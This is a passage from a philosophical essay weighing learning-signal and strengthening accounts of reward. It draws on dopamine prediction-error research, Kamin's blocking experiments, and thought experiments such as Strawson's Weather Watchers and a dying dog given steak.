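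Schroeder requires only that a representation have content, belong to a perceptual or cognitive part of the brain, and be able to pass output to the reward system. It need not be conscious. He counts as a representation the activity by which the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, monitors blood sugar and body temperature.

This gives some surprising answers about what a person's reward is. Schroeder, as Katz reports, concludes that a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll wants it only as a means, because the wanting comes and goes with her appetite. She wants the roll in order to keep her blood sugar and similar quantities near their proper levels, which she wants for its own sake. Katz objects that this can't be all she wants for its own sake. Schroeder can reply that people often don't know what they intrinsically desire, but then the account fits less well with the ordinary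 judgements about hiking trips and cars that made it attractive.

### How a signal changes what Juan does

*The Reward System Theory of Desire* (2018), Atheist Ethicist's blog post about Arpaly and Schroeder's book, quotes their description of the learning. After one mental state causes another, the brain unconsciously releases a positive, negative or neutral signal. A positive signal makes the first state more disposed to cause the second in future, other things being equal. A negative signal makes it less disposed to, and a neutral signal leaves the disposition unchanged.

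Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner. Juan sees his partner approach and takes a matching step backward. She smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then the smile, or something it signifies, is a reward for him. The signal strengthens the link between seeing her approach and stepping back, so he is more likely to step back next time. If she winces instead and his brain releases a negative signal, the link weakens.

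The smile probably matters to Juan because it shows that his partner approves of him. Arpaly and Schroeder would then say that he intrinsically desires her approval and wants the smile as an instance of it.

On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Juan's desire for his partner's approval is the standing organisation by which a representation of her approval helps to produce the signal. This organisation explains why the link between seeing and stepping gets stronger, but it is neither the seeing nor the stepping. Atheist Ethicist reads Arpaly and Schroeder as identifying desire with the mental state that does the causing, and suggests identifying it with the state that gets changed. But in Juan's case the state that does the causing is his perception of his partner approaching, which nobody would call a desire for her approval.

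### Prediction error

How strong the signal is depends on what Juan expected as well as on what he got. In the simplest theories of reinforcement learning, the signal carries a prediction error:

δ = r − V

Here r is the reward received, V is the reward expected, and δ (the Greek letter delta) is the error. The learner then revises its expectation by some fraction of the error. This fraction is the learning rate, α:

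new V = V + α × δ

Suppose that each smile is worth 1 to Juan, that he expects nothing at first, and that his learning rate is 0.5.

| Smile | Expected (V) | Received (r) | Error (δ) | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Each smile halves the remaining error, so Juan learns a lot from the first few and very little from the twentieth. If his partner doesn't smile the fourth time, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, so his brain releases a negative signal and his expectation falls to about 0.44.

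Schroeder's definition still counts the approval of Juan's partner as a reward once Juan fully expects the smiles, and it would be odd if it didn't. Each expected smile produces an error of zero and so a neutral signal, but Schroeder requires only that representing the event tend to contribute to a positive signal. A fully expected smile contributes 1 to the calculation, because without it the error would have been −1 instead of 0. The account also uses this contribution to measure the size of a reward, so a strong desire is one whose object, when represented, contributes a lot to the signal. Vlaovic hopes to use this to compare how much different people want things, by measuring the signals in their brains.

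The formula in the table leaves out that, in fuller versions of the theory, an unexpected sign that a reward is coming also produces a positive error. If Juan's partner always smiles during a certain tune, its opening bars may come to produce a positive signal in him. The word "directly" in the 2014 definition seems meant to exclude such cases. As Katz explains Schroeder's theory, an intrinsic desire requires a representation that can keep sending reward signals even if it is no longer associated with other things. If the smiles stopped, the tune would soon lose its effect, so Juan doesn't intrinsically desire to hear it.

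Vlaovic illustrates the process in the brain with Khan, who wants the United States to abolish the death penalty. Before she hears any news, her nucleus accumbens has predicted how rewarding the near future will be. When she learns that lawmakers have abolished the death penalty, her cortex represents this fact, and one area of it, the orbitofrontal cortex, classes the fact as rewarding to some degree. The nucleus accumbens calculates the difference between this degree of reward and the prediction. Two clusters of cells in the brainstem, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta, then send the result to much of the rest of the brain by releasing dopamine. These cells normally fire at a low, steady rate, but they speed up when things go better than predicted and slow down when things go worse, so dopamine can carry both positive and negative errors.

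Some details are less certain. Vlaovic says only that the nucleus accumbens seems to make the prediction, perhaps with help from a neighbouring structure. Schroeder also expected neuroscientists to find a separate centre for punishment signals, but he admitted the evidence for one was much weaker.

### The natural-kind argument

Even if brains do learn this way, it doesn't follow that being a reward consists in producing the signal. Pleasure and stronger behaviour are also typical of rewards. Tan, following Schroeder, argues for the learning signal roughly as follows:

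1. Rewards have several typical effects. They strengthen behaviour, give pleasure, and change how an agent perceives and thinks.
2. One learning signal causes all these effects.
3. The essential feature of a kind of thing is the one that best explains its typical features.

Tan concludes that something is a reward because it tends to produce the learning signal. Arpaly and Schroeder argue similarly about desire. They hold that the familiar effects of desire help us identify it, much as being clear and drinkable helps us identify water, but that it may turn out that none of these effects is essential to desire.

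The list of typical effects is more disputable than it looks. Most people would accept that rewards strengthen behaviour and give pleasure, but few would have thought to mention changes in perception, which are on Tan's list because of a study of rats' hearing by Bao, Chan and Merzenich. The list also omits that people usually seek rewards before they get them. Someone may save for years to see the ocean for the first time. The signal that the ocean will produce when they arrive can't explain the saving, and the ocean hasn't produced any earlier signals. Schroeder can say that the saver is already organised to respond to the ocean, and that imagining it has some effect now. But then that organisation explains the saving, and the signal on arrival is another of its effects. Pober instead identifies desires with the reward system's predictions, partly because he thinks these fit better with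 what people seem to want.

### Does one signal cause all the effects?

The evidence that a single signal underlies the effects of reward is quite good in the case of action. Dopamine cells connect to the parts of the brain that select movements, and people with the most severe Parkinson's disease, which destroys many of these cells, lose the ability to move voluntarily. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that rats genetically engineered to have no working dopamine system starve unless people feed them artificially or stimulate them with caffeine. Katz criticises much of Schroeder's neuroscience but agrees that his account of how dopamine guides action and learning is well supported, at least as a first approximation.

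The evidence is weaker for pleasure. Tan mentions that rats still seem to enjoy sugar after severe damage to their dopamine cells, and infers only that the dopamine signal isn't necessary for pleasure. This concedes more than Tan allows, because sugar is one of the clearest examples of a reward, and its pleasantness here does not depend on the signal that is supposed to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports evidence that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system. Schroeder could still hold that the signal is the normal cause of pleasure and that other causes can take over. But Katz points out that pleasures we fully expect and the pleasantness of a relaxed mood don't fit this account well either. Once Juan expects every smile, the prediction error is zero, but presumably he still enjoys the smiles.

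It is also uncertain what the dopamine cells signal. On the standard view, which Schultz defends, they carry a prediction error that the brain uses for learning. Katz replies that the signal is more mixed, because the cells also respond to novelty and uncertainty. He cites a finding that 14 percent of midbrain dopamine cells fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain, at least when the animal might be able to control them. He suggests that dopamine might represent opportunity or challenge rather than reward.

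The neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks instead that dopamine gives things incentive salience, which makes them attractive to an animal whether or not the animal enjoys them. Tan cites Berridge's work in support of the learning-signal account because the work separates wanting from pleasure. But as Pober notes, Berridge doesn't think the brain structures in question compute expected and received reward. If Berridge is right, dopamine makes a hungry rat want food now, which is separate from teaching it what to do next time. One could then argue that a reward is whatever the brain makes attractive, and the argument would be as good as Tan's.

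Jeong and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), also challenged the prediction-error view. They proposed that when something meaningful happens, an animal looks back to learn what tends to come before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. They found that dopamine release in mice fitted this proposal better than it fitted prediction error. Qian and colleagues, in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), then compared the two on a new task. Mice first learned that a cue predicted a reward. When the experimenters added rewards without warning, the dopamine response to the cue shrank, but not when the added rewards had their own cue. Jeong and colleagues' model couldn't account for this difference, but a prediction-error model could if it represented the time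 between trials suitably.

This result favours the standard view, though it concerns only one kind of task. It also matters less to the learning-signal account than one might expect, because dopamine drives learning on both proposals and Schroeder doesn't define reward in terms of dopamine. He allows that a system with no neurons could learn in the required way, which is why Tan thinks machines could have desires. Pober similarly says that, to his knowledge, nobody has challenged the idea that brains process and predict reward values, whichever structures do it.

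This defence protects the definition but not the argument for it. The natural-kind argument requires one signal that causes the learning, the pleasure and the changes in action. If the brain calculates prediction errors in one place and makes things attractive in another, there is still a learning signal, but it is not the common cause of all three, which was the reason for calling it essential. Learning may not be a single process either. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, distinguish at least two methods. In one, an animal gradually builds a stored estimate of how good a situation or action is. In the other, it uses its knowledge of its surroundings to work out what is likely to happen. The table of Juan's smiles illustrates only the first.

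Even if one system does produce all the effects, we still have to identify which of its activities is the essential one. Carolyn Morillo, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares with Schroeder's, also started from the dopamine system as the common source of what we associate with desire, but she concluded that its activity is pleasure. The rats that enjoy sugar without dopamine are evidence against her view, but neither they nor the Parkinson's evidence shows that Schroeder was right to choose learning. The review of *In Praise of Desire* notes that every desire might need the dopamine system to produce action even if some desires are located elsewhere, for example in our judgements about what would be best. Atheist Ethicist makes the related point that evidence about the reward system as a whole can't establish which part of it makes something a reward.

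### One essence or a cluster

According to Pober, most philosophers who think that mental states are natural kinds hold that a kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Such a kind doesn't need what Kripke and Putnam thought a kind has, which is one essential feature that best explains the rest. Arpaly and Schroeder claim only that a natural kind is one that scientists find useful for explaining, predicting and controlling things. Several overlapping kinds could be useful in that way, so Schroeder might be right that scientists need the category of things that produce learning signals, while someone else is right that they also need the category of things that animals enjoy.

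The philosopher Alan Goldman argues that desire has no single essence but is a cluster concept. Several criteria are together enough for a clear case of desire, but none is necessary or sufficient alone. *Desire's Own Reasons*, which adopts Goldman's approach, lists as criteria being motivated to bring something about, feeling positively about the prospect of it, having one's attention drawn to it and possibly judging it good. Goldman argues that Arpaly and Schroeder's theory gives neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for desire, and that it explains less than the cluster does. He also thinks psychologists could keep the concept of desire without reducing it to anything in the brain.

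One could say the same about reward. Juan's partner's approval is a clear case because it strengthens his dancing, pleases him, attracts him and produces learning signals. Something that produced a learning signal but had none of the other features would be a reward on Schroeder's account and at best a borderline case on a cluster view. A cluster theorist can therefore explain why people hesitate over such cases, whereas Schroeder has to say that one side of the hesitation is mistaken. But a cluster view doesn't explain why these features occur together so often. If a single signal did cause them all, that would be a good reason to prefer Schroeder's account. The evidence for a single cause is strong for action but weak for pleasure, so the case for his account is weaker than Tan suggests.

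Hartner (2014) goes further in *From desire to subjective value*. He doubts that brain science will keep everyday concepts such as belief and desire and tell us more about them, as philosophers who turn to it usually assume. He argues that neuroeconomics, which combines economic models of choice with recordings of brain activity, is developing its own concept of subjective value that doesn't translate neatly into talk of desires. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) likewise list the idea that the reward system is the key to understanding desire among the dogmas they want philosophers to re-examine.

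Hartner's argument threatens Schroeder's theory of desire more than his theory of reward. "Reward" is already a technical term in the sciences Schroeder draws on, so scientists are unlikely to drop it.

### Strengthening inside the agent

A strengthening theorist might accept everything so far about how brains learn but deny that it supports a rival account. Arpaly and Schroeder write that there is "nothing positive" about a positive learning signal beyond the fact that it strengthens the relevant dispositions. So to constitute a smile as a reward is to be organised so that representing the smile tends to produce a signal that strengthens dispositions. This looks like the strengthening account with an extra step. The smile is still a reward because of its power to strengthen dispositions, and Schroeder has explained how it does so.

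Tan and Schroeder can reply that the signal doesn't have to strengthen behaviour. In a study by Bao, Chan and Merzenich, the researchers played rats a tone of a particular frequency and then stimulated their dopamine cells. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process that frequency better. When the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there, the cortex didn't reorganise. The rats didn't have to do anything to learn in this way. The stimulation strengthened a disposition to hear, and Tan thinks a signal can also strengthen dispositions to think in certain ways.

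The researchers stimulated the cells directly and gave the rats no food or other reward, so the study shows only what dopamine can do. If rewards can have the same effect, the learning-signal account does differ from Skinner's, because something could be a reward by changing only how an agent perceives or thinks. But strengthening is still what makes the signal a learning signal. A theorist who no longer restricts strengthening to behaviour can say that a reward is whatever can strengthen any of an agent's dispositions. Tan comes close to granting this by saying that the signal is a learning signal only insofar as it can produce, among other things, learned behaviour.

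Tan's other reply is that the signal creates only a potential for learning, and learning may not follow, as in the case of the blocked receptors. This helps with the worry about circularity. If Greg's boss gives him a raise, it is trivial on this account to say that a learning signal tends to occur in him because the raise was a reward. It isn't trivial to say that he learned something because of it, since something could have prevented the learning even though the signal occurred. Tan's reply also means that Schroeder's remark about rewards triggering learning is a little too strong, since a reward might trigger only the signal.

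However, the reply doesn't separate the two accounts. A potential for learning is a potential for some disposition to become stronger, and strengthening theorists already define reward in terms of a power that may go unused, just as sugar is soluble even if it never dissolves.

A learning-signal theorist could try to define a learning signal by what it represents instead of by what it does. A signal would then be a learning signal if it represented the difference between reward received and reward expected, even if brain damage had cut it off from everything it would normally change. This definition doesn't mention strengthening, but it does mention reward, so we would have to know what counts as a reward before we could say which signals are learning signals. One could define the reward received by its place in the calculation of prediction error, as the quantity that the agent's expectations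 gradually come to match. But expectations come to match it through learning, and learning again consists of some dispositions becoming stronger and others weaker.

In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder defines a reward signal by its effects, as an event that causes "a characteristic, mathematically describable form of learning". On that definition, the learning-signal account still treats strengthening as part of what a reward is, but restricts how it can happen. Juan's partner's smile is a reward only if it works through his representation of it and produces the kind of signal that learning theory describes. The simplest strengthening account requires only that he steps back more readily afterwards.

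## Can there be reward without stronger behaviour?

After his partner smiles for the twentieth time, Juan is hardly any readier to step back than he was after the nineteenth, yet her smile is presumably still a reward for him. This is a problem for the claim that rewards always strengthen behaviour. More unusual cases are needed to refute the weaker claims that rewards tend to strengthen behaviour, or that they would do so in a creature able to act.

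### Expected and disappointing rewards

In an experiment published in 1992, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues taught monkeys to reach for a lever when a small light came on, and gave them a drop of juice for doing so. In early trials, many of the monkeys' dopamine cells fired rapidly when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had mastered the task, the cells responded to the light and no longer to the juice. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* (Runyon, Bui and colleagues, 2024) traces the hypothesis that dopamine cells signal prediction error to observations of this shift. If the hypothesis is right, the juice in late trials did nothing to make reaching more likely, though the monkeys were still reaching to get it.

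Recordings from brain cells are only indirect evidence about strengthening, but Leon Kamin's work on blocking, from the late 1960s, provides evidence from behaviour. An animal first learns that a noise predicts some outcome. The experimenter then presents the noise and a light together, followed by the same outcome, and later tests the light alone. The animal hardly responds to the light, whereas an animal trained on both signals from the start responds to it readily. Kamin used electric shocks, but experimenters have found the same effect with food. Schultz (2006), in *Behavioral Theories and the Neurophysiology of Reward*, concludes that a fully predicted reward adds nothing to learning, even when it comes at the right moment and the signal is a reliable guide to it.

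On the usual explanation, the animal adds up the predictions of all the signals present. If the noise already predicts a reward of 1 and the light predicts 0, the total prediction is 1. A reward of 1 then produces no prediction error, so the animal learns nothing about the light. This result concerns what animals learn about signals rather than what they learn to do, so it is relevant to the strengthening account only if actions follow the same rule, as prediction-error theories imply.

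A reward that falls short of expectation can even weaken behaviour. Pober describes a man called Homer who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. Pober thinks Homer received no reward. But suppose instead that the bar had been fairly good, worth 3 to Homer when he had expected 5. The prediction error is 3 − 5 = −2, so his brain produces a negative signal and he becomes less likely to buy another. It would be odd to deny that the bar was a reward just because he had hoped for a better one.

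These cases refute the claim that rewards always strengthen behaviour, but not the claim that they tend to. The same bar would have strengthened Homer's habit if he had expected only 1, and the juice did strengthen reaching when the monkeys were new to the task. The theorist can also predict that a reward will fail to strengthen behaviour when it is no better than the agent expected, so the explanation isn't an excuse invented after each failure.

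Someone who wants to maintain that rewards always strengthen behaviour could count a behaviour as strengthened if it ends up stronger than it would have been without the reward. If Homer's wrapper had been empty, the error would have been −5 and his habit would have weakened more, so the disappointing bar left the habit stronger than an empty wrapper would have. The expected juice likewise kept the monkeys reaching. However, things that aren't rewards can do this too. Suppose an anaesthetic knocks a monkey out just before it notices that no juice is coming. The anaesthetic keeps the habit of reaching from weakening, but nobody would call it a reward.

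### A treat before death

An old dog sits, its owner gives it a piece of steak, and moments later it dies. It will never sit for steak again, but the steak was surely a reward. Whether it strengthened anything depends on how quickly the dog learned. If the dog's brain changed before it died, its disposition to sit had already become stronger, and the case is not a counterexample to any version of the strengthening account.

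Dispositions often exist without showing themselves. A vase is fragile even if it never falls, and it is still fragile when packed in foam, though it would then survive a fall. Some dispositions would disappear just when they were about to show themselves. Suppose a live wire has a device that cuts the current whenever anything touches the wire. One might say the wire is disposed to give shocks, although nobody who touches it will get one. Philosophers call such dispositions "finkish" and disagree about how to describe them. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, sets these cases aside because it is unclear whether the agent really has the disposition.

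If the dog died before its brain had time to change, the steak didn't strengthen even a hidden disposition, so the claim that rewards always strengthen behaviour is false. But the steak had the power to strengthen the dog's behaviour, so rewards may still tend to strengthen behaviour.

Suppose instead that the dog's illness had already destroyed its ability to learn, though it still enjoyed its food. Steak could not make this dog more likely to sit, however long it lived. If the steak was a reward, then a reward doesn't even need to have a tendency to strengthen the agent's behaviour. Steak strengthens the behaviour of dogs in general, but that doesn't make it a reward for this dog, because rewards are relative to agents. A theorist who defines rewards by their effect on behaviour has to say either that the steak was merely pleasant, or that it was a reward because it would have strengthened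 the dog's behaviour if the dog had been able to learn.

### The Weather Watchers

Unlike the dog, which could act but not learn, the creatures in the better-known counterexample cannot act. Galen Strawson devised it for the debate about desire, where philosophers had already produced many examples of people who want things they can do nothing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who wants a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Such examples count against the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, but not against the strengthening account, because a reward can strengthen behaviour that did nothing to produce it. If the committee's good news comes while she is checking her email, she may check it more often.

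To challenge the strengthening account, a critic needs a creature with no behaviour at all. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and passionately interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but their bodies are built so that they can't do anything. He adds that they are "not even disposed to behave in any way", in a passage that Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker quote in Lauria and Deonna's collection.

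Tan turns the case against the strengthening account of reward. Tan's Weather Watchers feel hope on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones. Light showers delight them, and thunderstorms may frighten them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sunshine is a reward for a Weather Watcher.
2. Weather Watchers cannot act.
3. Nothing can be disposed to act unless it is able to act.
4. So Weather Watchers have no dispositions to act. (From 2 and 3)
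5. Sunshine cannot strengthen a disposition that a creature does not and cannot have.
6. So sunshine is a reward for a Weather Watcher but cannot strengthen its behaviour. (From 1, 4 and 5)

If the premises are true, rewards need not strengthen behaviour or even tend to. But a strengthening theorist can accept this conclusion and still claim that a reward would strengthen behaviour in a creature able to act. On this view, if a Weather Watcher could wave its branches, it would wave them more after the sun came out. Only premises 1 and 3 are open to dispute, because Strawson stipulates premise 2.

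### Does a disposition require an ability?

Tan regards premise 3 as trivially true. Tan argues that if people could be disposed to do things they cannot do, they could be disposed to photosynthesise, levitate and walk through walls.

Premise 3 is too strong as it stands. Milligan points out that paralysed people still have dispositions to act, and that they are frustrated partly because these dispositions don't lead to action. He regards a paralysed person as an incapacitated agent, whereas a Weather Watcher was never an agent at all. He also accepts Strawson's rule that a disposition's trigger can't include turning the thing into an agent. Without this rule, Milligan says, a heap of the chemicals that make up his body would share his disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone first organised it into a person like him. So Tan could weaken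 the premise to say that only agents have dispositions to act, and the argument would still go through.

Döring and Eker reject the weaker premise too. They imagine Wendy, a Weather Watcher who longs for snow and dislikes rain. She is by nature incapable of picturing things at will. If she could do so, and came to think that picturing snow would help to bring it about, she would picture snow. But if she could do so and came to think that picturing rain would help to bring rain, she wouldn't picture rain. On the standard logic of conditionals, any statement about what would happen if something impossible were true is true, so it is equally true that she would picture rain. Döring and Eker think the standard logic is wrong here because it ignores a real difference in Wendy's attitudes. They conclude that she has dispositions to act that she can never exercise.

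This gives a good answer to Tan's worry about photosynthesis. Wendy currently has something in her that favours snow over rain, but people have nothing in them that inclines them to photosynthesise, and the heap of chemicals has nothing in it that favours applauding over booing.

Milligan would say that Wendy is only disposed to acquire a disposition and doesn't yet have it. Some commentators on Strawson dismiss this distinction as a quibble, but Milligan thinks that ethics needs it. Gandhi might have tried to murder people if he had come to believe that serial murder was desirable, but it would be absurd to conclude that he already had a murderous disposition. Wendy's case is different because she already prefers snow. To make her picture it, we change only what she can do and what she thinks will work, whereas to make Gandhi a murderer we would have to change what he values.

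Even if Döring and Eker are right, they have shown only that Wendy is disposed to do things to bring about snow. On the strengthening account, snow is a reward for her only if its arrival makes her more disposed to repeat whatever she did just before. She might want snow very much and still be unable to learn from its arrival, like the dying dog with its steak. Her hidden dispositions therefore fit Rolls's definition of a reward, as something an animal will work for, better than they fit the strengthening account.

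The same point is a problem for the claim that snow would strengthen Wendy's behaviour if she could act. We would also have to imagine that she could learn, and if we gave her a learning system that responded to rain, rain would strengthen her behaviour instead. As with the stone turned into a child, the theorist has to hold something about her fixed, and the obvious candidate is that she already likes or wants snow.

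Döring and Eker themselves deny that the Weather Watchers desire anything. In their view, people can't desire something if they believe they can do nothing to help bring it about, so the Watchers merely wish for good weather. If desiring something is the same as constituting it as a reward, as Arpaly and Schroeder hold, then good weather isn't a reward for the Watchers. Tan replies that when people discover they can do something about what they wish for, their beliefs change but their attitude to the thing stays the same. That seems right for reward at least, since a win can be a reward for a football fan who doesn't believe that his cheering helps.

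### Mental acts and mere pleasures

A strengthening theorist might reply that sunshine could strengthen the mental behaviour of Strawson's Weather Watchers. If one of them was doing sums in its head when the sun came out, it might do more sums in future. Milligan takes Strawson to be concerned with overt, public behaviour rather than things like mental arithmetic, which would leave room for this reply. But according to Döring and Eker, the Weather Watchers can't perform mental acts either, because they have thoughts and feelings but can't initiate them.

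The Weather Watchers may lose less by lacking mental acts than one would expect. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) examines Strawson's later argument that relatively few mental events are actions, even in ordinary people. Strawson thinks we can prepare our minds to receive thoughts, but we don't intentionally control the decisions, judgements and creative ideas that result. If he is right, a creature without mental acts could have much the same mental life as a person sitting quietly.

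The Weather Watcher might also form mental habits. If sunshine has often followed a gap in the clouds, seeing a gap may bring sunshine to mind more readily. This would strengthen a link between mental states without the Weather Watcher doing anything. A theorist could call such links behaviour, but then "behaviour" covers almost anything a mind does, and the account is no longer the one Skinner's experiments supported.

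One could also deny premise 1 and say that sunshine pleases the Weather Watchers without rewarding them. This fits the comparison between "reward" and "poison". Chocolate is a poison for dogs but not for an imaginary animal with no body chemistry for it to disrupt. Similarly, nothing would be a reward for a creature with no behaviour to strengthen.

The reply is harder to accept when applied to human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Strawson's creatures might include actual people who have lost their dispositions to act through neurological injury. Suppose a woman loved music before such an injury and loves it just as much afterwards. The reply implies that music used to be a reward for her and is now only a pleasure. The theorist can say this without contradiction, but a nurse choosing music for her would have no use for the distinction, and would need another word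 for what music was to her both before and after the injury.

### What the Weather Watchers feel and what they learn

Tan accepts premise 1 because the Weather Watchers delight in sunshine much as we delight in things we find rewarding. This is a reason to think that enjoyment makes something a reward. But Tan goes on to defend the learning-signal account, and Strawson's description of the creatures includes sensations and emotions but no learning signals.

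Suppose that the Weather Watchers were born with all their likes and dislikes, and that sunshine delights them every time without producing any learning signal. Anyone who thought that sunshine was a reward for Tan's Weather Watchers will probably think it is a reward for these too. But Tan's learning-signal account implies that it isn't, so this case is a counterexample to that account. Suppose instead that the Weather Watchers learn from sunshine but feel nothing. Tan has to say that sunshine is a reward for them, and the original story doesn't make this any more plausible.

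Tan could reply that hope involves learning. A Weather Watcher that feels hopeful when the clouds thin has probably learned that thin clouds often come before sunshine. But it could have learned this by noticing what usually follows what, as someone can learn the order of stations on a railway line without caring about any of them. It could also have been born with this expectation.

Strawson used the Weather Watchers to support a pleasure-based theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also argued that no mental state can be about anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. So the Weather Watchers don't give a reason to define reward by learning rather than pleasure. Tan's case for that has to rest on experiments in which people and animals seem to want things they don't enjoy.

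The philosopher Neil Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting doesn't require a disposition to act, but sees no reason why it should require pleasure either. In *Wanting and Affect*, he accuses Strawson of generalising from the human case, the same mistake Strawson finds in others. Roughley imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure as well, but still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. He thinks the core of wanting is an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that the sun shines", and that acting and enjoying are only typical symptoms of it. He concedes that we might not call this attitude alone "wanting" in the everyday sense.

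Calling sunshine a reward is even less natural when the creature merely notes that the weather has met its standard. On the goal-based account, sunshine is still a reward if this attitude counts as wanting it for its own sake. Roughley removed the Watchers' feelings from Strawson's original case, so people who find it hard to believe that sunshine is a reward in this version may be relying on those feelings when they judge the original. The Weather Watchers therefore count against the strengthening account mainly for people who already think that enjoying something is enough to make it a reward.

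### Changes in hearing and attention

Even animals that can act often learn from rewards without repeating what they did before. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell because food had regularly followed it. Schultz notes that the dog doesn't have to do anything for the food to arrive. The learning does show up in behaviour, since the dog responds to the bell in a new way, but the food need not strengthen what the dog was doing just before it came.

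The rats with the altered auditory cortex, which Tan uses to show that learning need not be behavioural, are a better example. Bao, Chan and Merzenich reported the experiment in 2001 in *Cortical remodelling induced by activity of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*. They wanted to know how the brain gives more space to sounds that matter to an animal. Researchers already suspected that dopamine was involved, because unexpected rewards activate dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area, and these cells connect widely to the cortex.

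Bao and his colleagues paired a tone with stimulation of these cells, then mapped the rats' auditory cortex, where different patches respond best to different frequencies. The area that responded to the paired tone had grown, and the areas for nearby frequencies had shrunk. A second auditory area, which responds poorly to such tones in untrained rats, had also begun to respond strongly and selectively to the paired tone. Tan reports that blocking the dopamine receptors in the auditory cortex prevented the reorganisation, so the dopamine had to act on the cortex itself.

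Tan reasonably counts this as learning, but a larger patch of cortex doesn't by itself prove that a rat hears a tone better.

The experiment is weak evidence for reward without stronger behaviour. The rats received no ordinary reward such as food, and if the stimulation counts as the reward, it probably could strengthen behaviour. Runyon and colleagues recount 1954 experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner found that stimulating a bundle of fibres that runs through this part of the brain reinforced a range of behaviours. Bao and his colleagues didn't make the stimulation depend on anything the rats did, but Skinner would have pointed out that the rats must have been doing something when it came. At most, the experiment is a case in which something that can strengthen behaviour changed the brain without strengthening behaviour.

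There is also evidence that ordinary rewards change what people attend to. In a 2011 experiment by Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis, volunteers searched for red or green circles and usually earned more money for finding one colour than the other. Later, when they no longer earned money, they had to look for an odd shape and ignore colour. They were slower when one of the other shapes had the colour that used to pay well. Psychologists usually distinguish attention guided by a person's goals from attention captured by something bright or surprising. The colour drew attention even though it was neither useful nor especially conspicuous. Runyon and colleagues, reviewing more recent work, say this distinction tends to fail for things associated with reward.

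Whether the money strengthened behaviour depends partly on how the volunteers attended to the colour. Runyon and colleagues note that people can orient towards something overtly or covertly. Turning one's eyes towards a red circle is overt behaviour, and money can strengthen it as food strengthens lever pressing. Someone can also attend to the circle covertly, while keeping their eyes still. A disposition to do this isn't a disposition to behave in any ordinary sense, even though the experimenters detected it through slower responses. Either way, the money could also have strengthened behaviour, since the volunteers would presumably have pressed a button more often if pressing it had paid.

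The experiments on hearing and attention therefore show that learning from reward need not be behavioural, but not that a reward can lack the power to strengthen behaviour. To show that, a critic would need an example of a reward that could change how an agent perceives or thinks but could never change what it does. A Weather Watcher that learned to hear approaching rain more clearly would be an example if the rain were a reward for it. The strengthening theorist could then adopt the broader account, on which a reward is whatever can strengthen any of an agent's dispositions.

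The broader learning-signal account still has trouble with the dog that enjoys its steak but can no longer learn anything. Whether the steak is a reward depends on which part of the dog's brain the illness has damaged. The steak is a reward if the brain still produces the signal but the signal can't change anything, and it isn't a reward if the brain no longer produces the signal, however much the dog enjoys it.

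## Can behaviour be strengthened by something that is not a reward?

The dying dog and the Weather Watchers were possible cases of reward without strengthening. The strengthening account would also be false if something could strengthen behaviour without being a reward. Habits are an obvious candidate, because people seem to become more likely to do something just by having done it before. A student who takes a seat by the wall in the first lecture because the others are taken may still be sitting there in the tenth, though nothing good has come of sitting there.

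If repetition alone produced her habit of taking the same seat, a strengthening theorist doesn't have to find a reward in it, because no later event strengthened her choice. But it is hard to be sure of this in everyday life, since she may have been relieved each time not to have to look for a seat. To find out whether repetition can strengthen behaviour by itself, researchers need to see what happens in the brain.

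### A teaching signal for movements

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to sort sounds. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of overlapping tones, and then went to a port on the left or the right. One side gave water after mostly low tones and the other after mostly high ones. As the mice did this, the researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions.

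In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse got its reward and dipped when it didn't, as the prediction-error theory implies. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine hardly responded to rewards. It rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that this second signal is an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how far its brain predicted that action. If the action taken counts as 1 and P is the strength of the prediction, the error is

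δ = 1 − P

Suppose a mouse hears high tones and goes left. Early in training, its brain might predict the move left with a strength of 0.2, which gives an error of 0.8. If each error strengthens the link between high tones and going left, the prediction might later reach 0.9, leaving an error of 0.1. This calculation doesn't include the size of the reward.

The recordings fitted this proposal well. The movement signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and this wasn't just because they had begun to move differently. The signal was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, and it didn't change when a reward was larger or smaller than the mouse expected.

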